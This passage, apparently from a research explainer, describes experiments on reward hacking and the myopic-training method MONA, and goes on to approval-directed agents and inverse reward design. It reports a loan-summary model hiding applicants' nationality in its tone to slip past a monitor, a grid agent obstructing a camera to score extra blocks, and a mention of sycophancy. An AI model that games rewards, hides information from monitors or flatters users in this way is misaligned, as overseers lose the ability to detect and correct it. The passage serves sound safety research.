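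In another setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model exceeded this because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, which a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality rarely detected. The MONA model scored about 0.4. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's stayed about the same.

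In one run of this experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information in the tone. They suspect it did so because earlier training had already made it reluctant to mention nationality, not because of the penalty.

The third setting was a four-by-four grid called Camera Dropbox, where the agent is supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the run when it detects a block going in, but the agent can obstruct the camera and then push in more than one. Each block earns 1 and each step subtracts 0.01. A run lasts at most 50 steps, so the step penalties total at most 0.5, which is less than the reward for a second block. The agent learned to obstruct the camera under ordinary training and to push in only one block under MONA.

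The approval in this setting came from the value of a policy that pushes in one block and stops. The researchers could calculate it because they had written down the intended reward, which subtracts 1 for every block after the first. They then added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer. With more noise, the agent had to look several steps ahead to do the task well, and looking further ahead made hacking more likely. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without hacking over a range of horizons.

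MONA might have worked only because the agent never discovered the hack. To rule this out, the researchers started one training run from a policy that always hacked. The agent stopped hacking under MONA, which shows that the method changes the agent's incentives as well as what it tries.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer could judge an action by having another program finish the task and checking how well it does. Setlur and colleagues compute their progress rewards from such completions. These rewards suit mathematics because the verifier's final score is close to what the designer wants. Under MONA, overseers can't judge actions this way, because an agent could learn to exploit the outcome.

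Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the loan applications. A frozen copy of the model decided on each loan after reading the summary, and the result of that decision became the approval for the summary. The model writing the summaries soon learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its writing, and nationality affected the decisions again. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later steps, but the approval still rewarded it for steering the model that finished the task.

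The risk grows as real outcomes influence the approval more. An overseer who asks "would this step help me finish the task?" is very safe but restrictive. An overseer who predicts how useful the step will be to the agent can approve more plans, because people can often judge a plan they could not have made. A prediction market might give even better forecasts, but its traders could notice that a hack will earn a high reward and bid up the approval without telling the overseer why. If the overseer runs the agent to the end and uses the sum of its actual rewards as the approval, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

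### Christiano's approval-directed agents

Farquhar and colleagues trace their idea to a 2014 essay by Paul Christiano, later the first author of the Atari study. Arbital reproduces the essay as *Approval directed agents*. Christiano imagines an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after long consideration, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rates the action itself, so nobody has to write down a goal for Arthur to pursue.

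Christiano concedes that the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by whichever of Arthur and Hugh is less able, since Arthur acts only on what looks good to both. This limit is less strict than it sounds because most of Hugh's ratings are hypothetical. For each of many small decisions, Arthur can predict what Hugh would conclude after hours of thought, with assistants and powerful computers. An approval-directed agent could also help Hugh oversee a more capable successor.

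The main attraction is that failures should be less harmful. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Christiano expects the agent to be half-hearted. An agent with a slightly wrong goal might instead work against its users and hide the problem from them.

The ratings still have to reflect how bad each mistake would be. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, but believes that Hugh knows for certain. If Hugh gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives −100 for driving onto a bridge that collapses and 0.9 for stopping when the bridge is safe, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 and stopping has one of 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.90, so Arthur stops.

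Christiano himself questioned whether such an agent would be useful without an extremely capable overseer, whether examples alone could teach it what approval means, and whether an intelligent version would develop goals internally. Farquhar and colleagues addressed part of the first doubt, because their agents learned useful behaviour from approval that covered only a narrow part of each task.

### What MONA gives up

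The overseer's foresight limits a MONA agent, too. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later admired. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would probably never have found this move, because no overseer would have approved it. They argue that the reward in Go is perfect, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the reward may be wrong, a baffling plan that scores well could be brilliant or a hack, and people may be unable to tell which. They consider losing the brilliant plans worth accepting for systems far more capable than people, but in early 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, whose hacks developers could still detect and correct.

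MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. When a language model earns approval for a whole answer, flattering the user is a single-step hack, so MONA would not have prevented GPT-4o's sycophancy. The agent still has an incentive to make its current action look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues reply that single steps are easier to judge than long plans, and that designers should make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. They admit that this might mean very short steps for a very capable agent.

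MONA usually gets a lower measured reward than ordinary training because it doesn't maximise the total of that reward. In the programming setting, the MONA model still did better on the good tests. But that comparison required good tests, and a designer who has them could use them as the reward. Without them, the designer sees only that MONA's measured reward is lower.

Even perfect short-sighted training can't guarantee that an agent never carries out a multi-step hack. An action that looks good for its own sake may happen to set one up. A model may also plan ahead for reasons its latest training doesn't reward, and Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo on this risk. They think an agent is much less likely to stumble on a harmful long plan than to find one by searching for it, but they have no proof.

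### A learned overseer that prevented almost everything

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) re-examined the results Farquhar and colleagues released for the camera setting and tried replacing the exact approval with a learned one. In the released neural-network results, the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of runs and did the task as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never hacked and did the task as intended in 99.9%. Heath reran the simpler, table-based version of the experiment but took these percentages from the original files, so they aren't an independent replication.

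For the learned approval, Heath trained one classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to the hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that mostly fails at the task has little opportunity to hack. Heath makes the same point and adds that the classifiers may have been too weak for the agent to learn anything from them. Training the classifiers also required examples of the hack, whereas MONA is meant to prevent hacks that nobody has recognised.

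### Treating the reward as evidence

MONA still adds approval to the immediate reward, and the agent takes the total literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argued that an agent shouldn't take even its task reward literally, because a designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind, and the reward is evidence of what the designer wants in those situations. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly treats the true reward as unknown to the agent and the reward it optimises as an approximation.

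In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, so the designer never thinks about lava. When the robot later encounters lava, it may drive straight through if it takes the reward literally, because the reward doesn't penalise it for doing so.

An agent that treats the reward as evidence uses Bayes' rule:

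P(goal | written reward) ∝ P(goal) × P(written reward | goal, training maps)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour on the training maps, as judged by the true goal. On maps without lava, the same reward works equally well for a designer who hates lava and one who doesn't mind it. The written reward therefore leaves the agent as uncertain about lava as before.

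The agent then has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose it gives a 90% chance that lava is harmless, which would make a short cut through it worth 8, and a 10% chance that lava is ruinous, which would make the short cut worth −12. The long way round is worth 5 in both cases. The short cut has an expected value of 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 12 = 6, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes the short cut. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, maximising the expectation is the same as planning with the average of the possible rewards. That weighted average is itself a single reward function, so the agent is again pursuing just one. They instead had their agent choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the long way round.

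In ordinary training, adding 20 to the value of every route changes nothing, but with this kind of caution, an added constant can change the agent's choice. Suppose we add 20 only under the possibility that lava is ruinous. The ranking of the routes under each possibility stays the same, but the short cut is now worth 8 in both cases, while the long way round is worth 5 or 25. The short cut has the better worst case, so the agent drives into the lava. The same problem can arise with preference models, because adding a constant to all their scores leaves the preferences unchanged. The agent therefore needs a common reference point across the possibilities. In the researchers' preliminary tests, the value of the agent's usual behaviour on the training maps worked best.

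On simulated maps, the cautious agents entered lava less often than agents that took the reward literally, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Avoiding lava was harder when a classifier had first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The cautious agents also avoid anything unfamiliar, even if it is valuable, such as a pot of gold.

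### Approval as evidence of the same goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled only the written reward, but they note that other researchers treat demonstrations and comparisons as evidence about what people want. Approval could also serve as such evidence. Griffith and colleagues' policy shaping already treats a trainer's labels as evidence about the best action, but treating them as evidence about the goal would also help in situations nobody has labelled.

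A thumbs-up for flattery shows how treating approval as evidence of what a user wants differs from adding it to the reward. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a user mainly wants praise and a 90% chance that the user wants the truth. It expects someone who wants praise to give a flattering answer a thumbs-up 90% of the time, and someone who wants the truth to do so 70% of the time, because they enjoy flattery too. After one thumbs-up, the chance that the user wants praise rises from 10% to only 12.5%. An agent that adds approval to its reward would count the thumbs-up in full, whatever the reason for it.

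But the calculation depends heavily on the agent's model of the user. Suppose people who want the truth also give flattery a thumbs-up 90% of the time. The ratings then carry no information about which kind of user this is. After 90 thumbs-up in 100 ratings, an agent that still assumes the rate is 70% will put the odds at about 12,500 to 1 that the user wants praise. It will then be as sycophantic as an agent that maximised the ratings.

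Treating two rewards as evidence about the true goal requires more than adding them, which takes only a weight. The designer needs a range of possible goals that includes something close to the true one, and a starting probability for each. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes little else about the possible goals, apart from a practical way to update the probabilities. The designer also needs a record of the situations each reward was written for, an account of how people make mistakes when they write rewards or give approval, and a rule for acting under uncertainty that does more than average over the possible goals.

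Hadfield-Menell and colleagues met these requirements only in small grid worlds, where the reward was a weighted sum of known features and the program could solve the planning problem again for each possible reward. They assumed that designers make independent random errors, and left systematic biases to later work. Users' bias towards agreeable answers is systematic, so applying the method to thumbs ratings would require a model of that bias. They suggest that the agent could also use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question, which would let it find the pot of gold without risking the lava.
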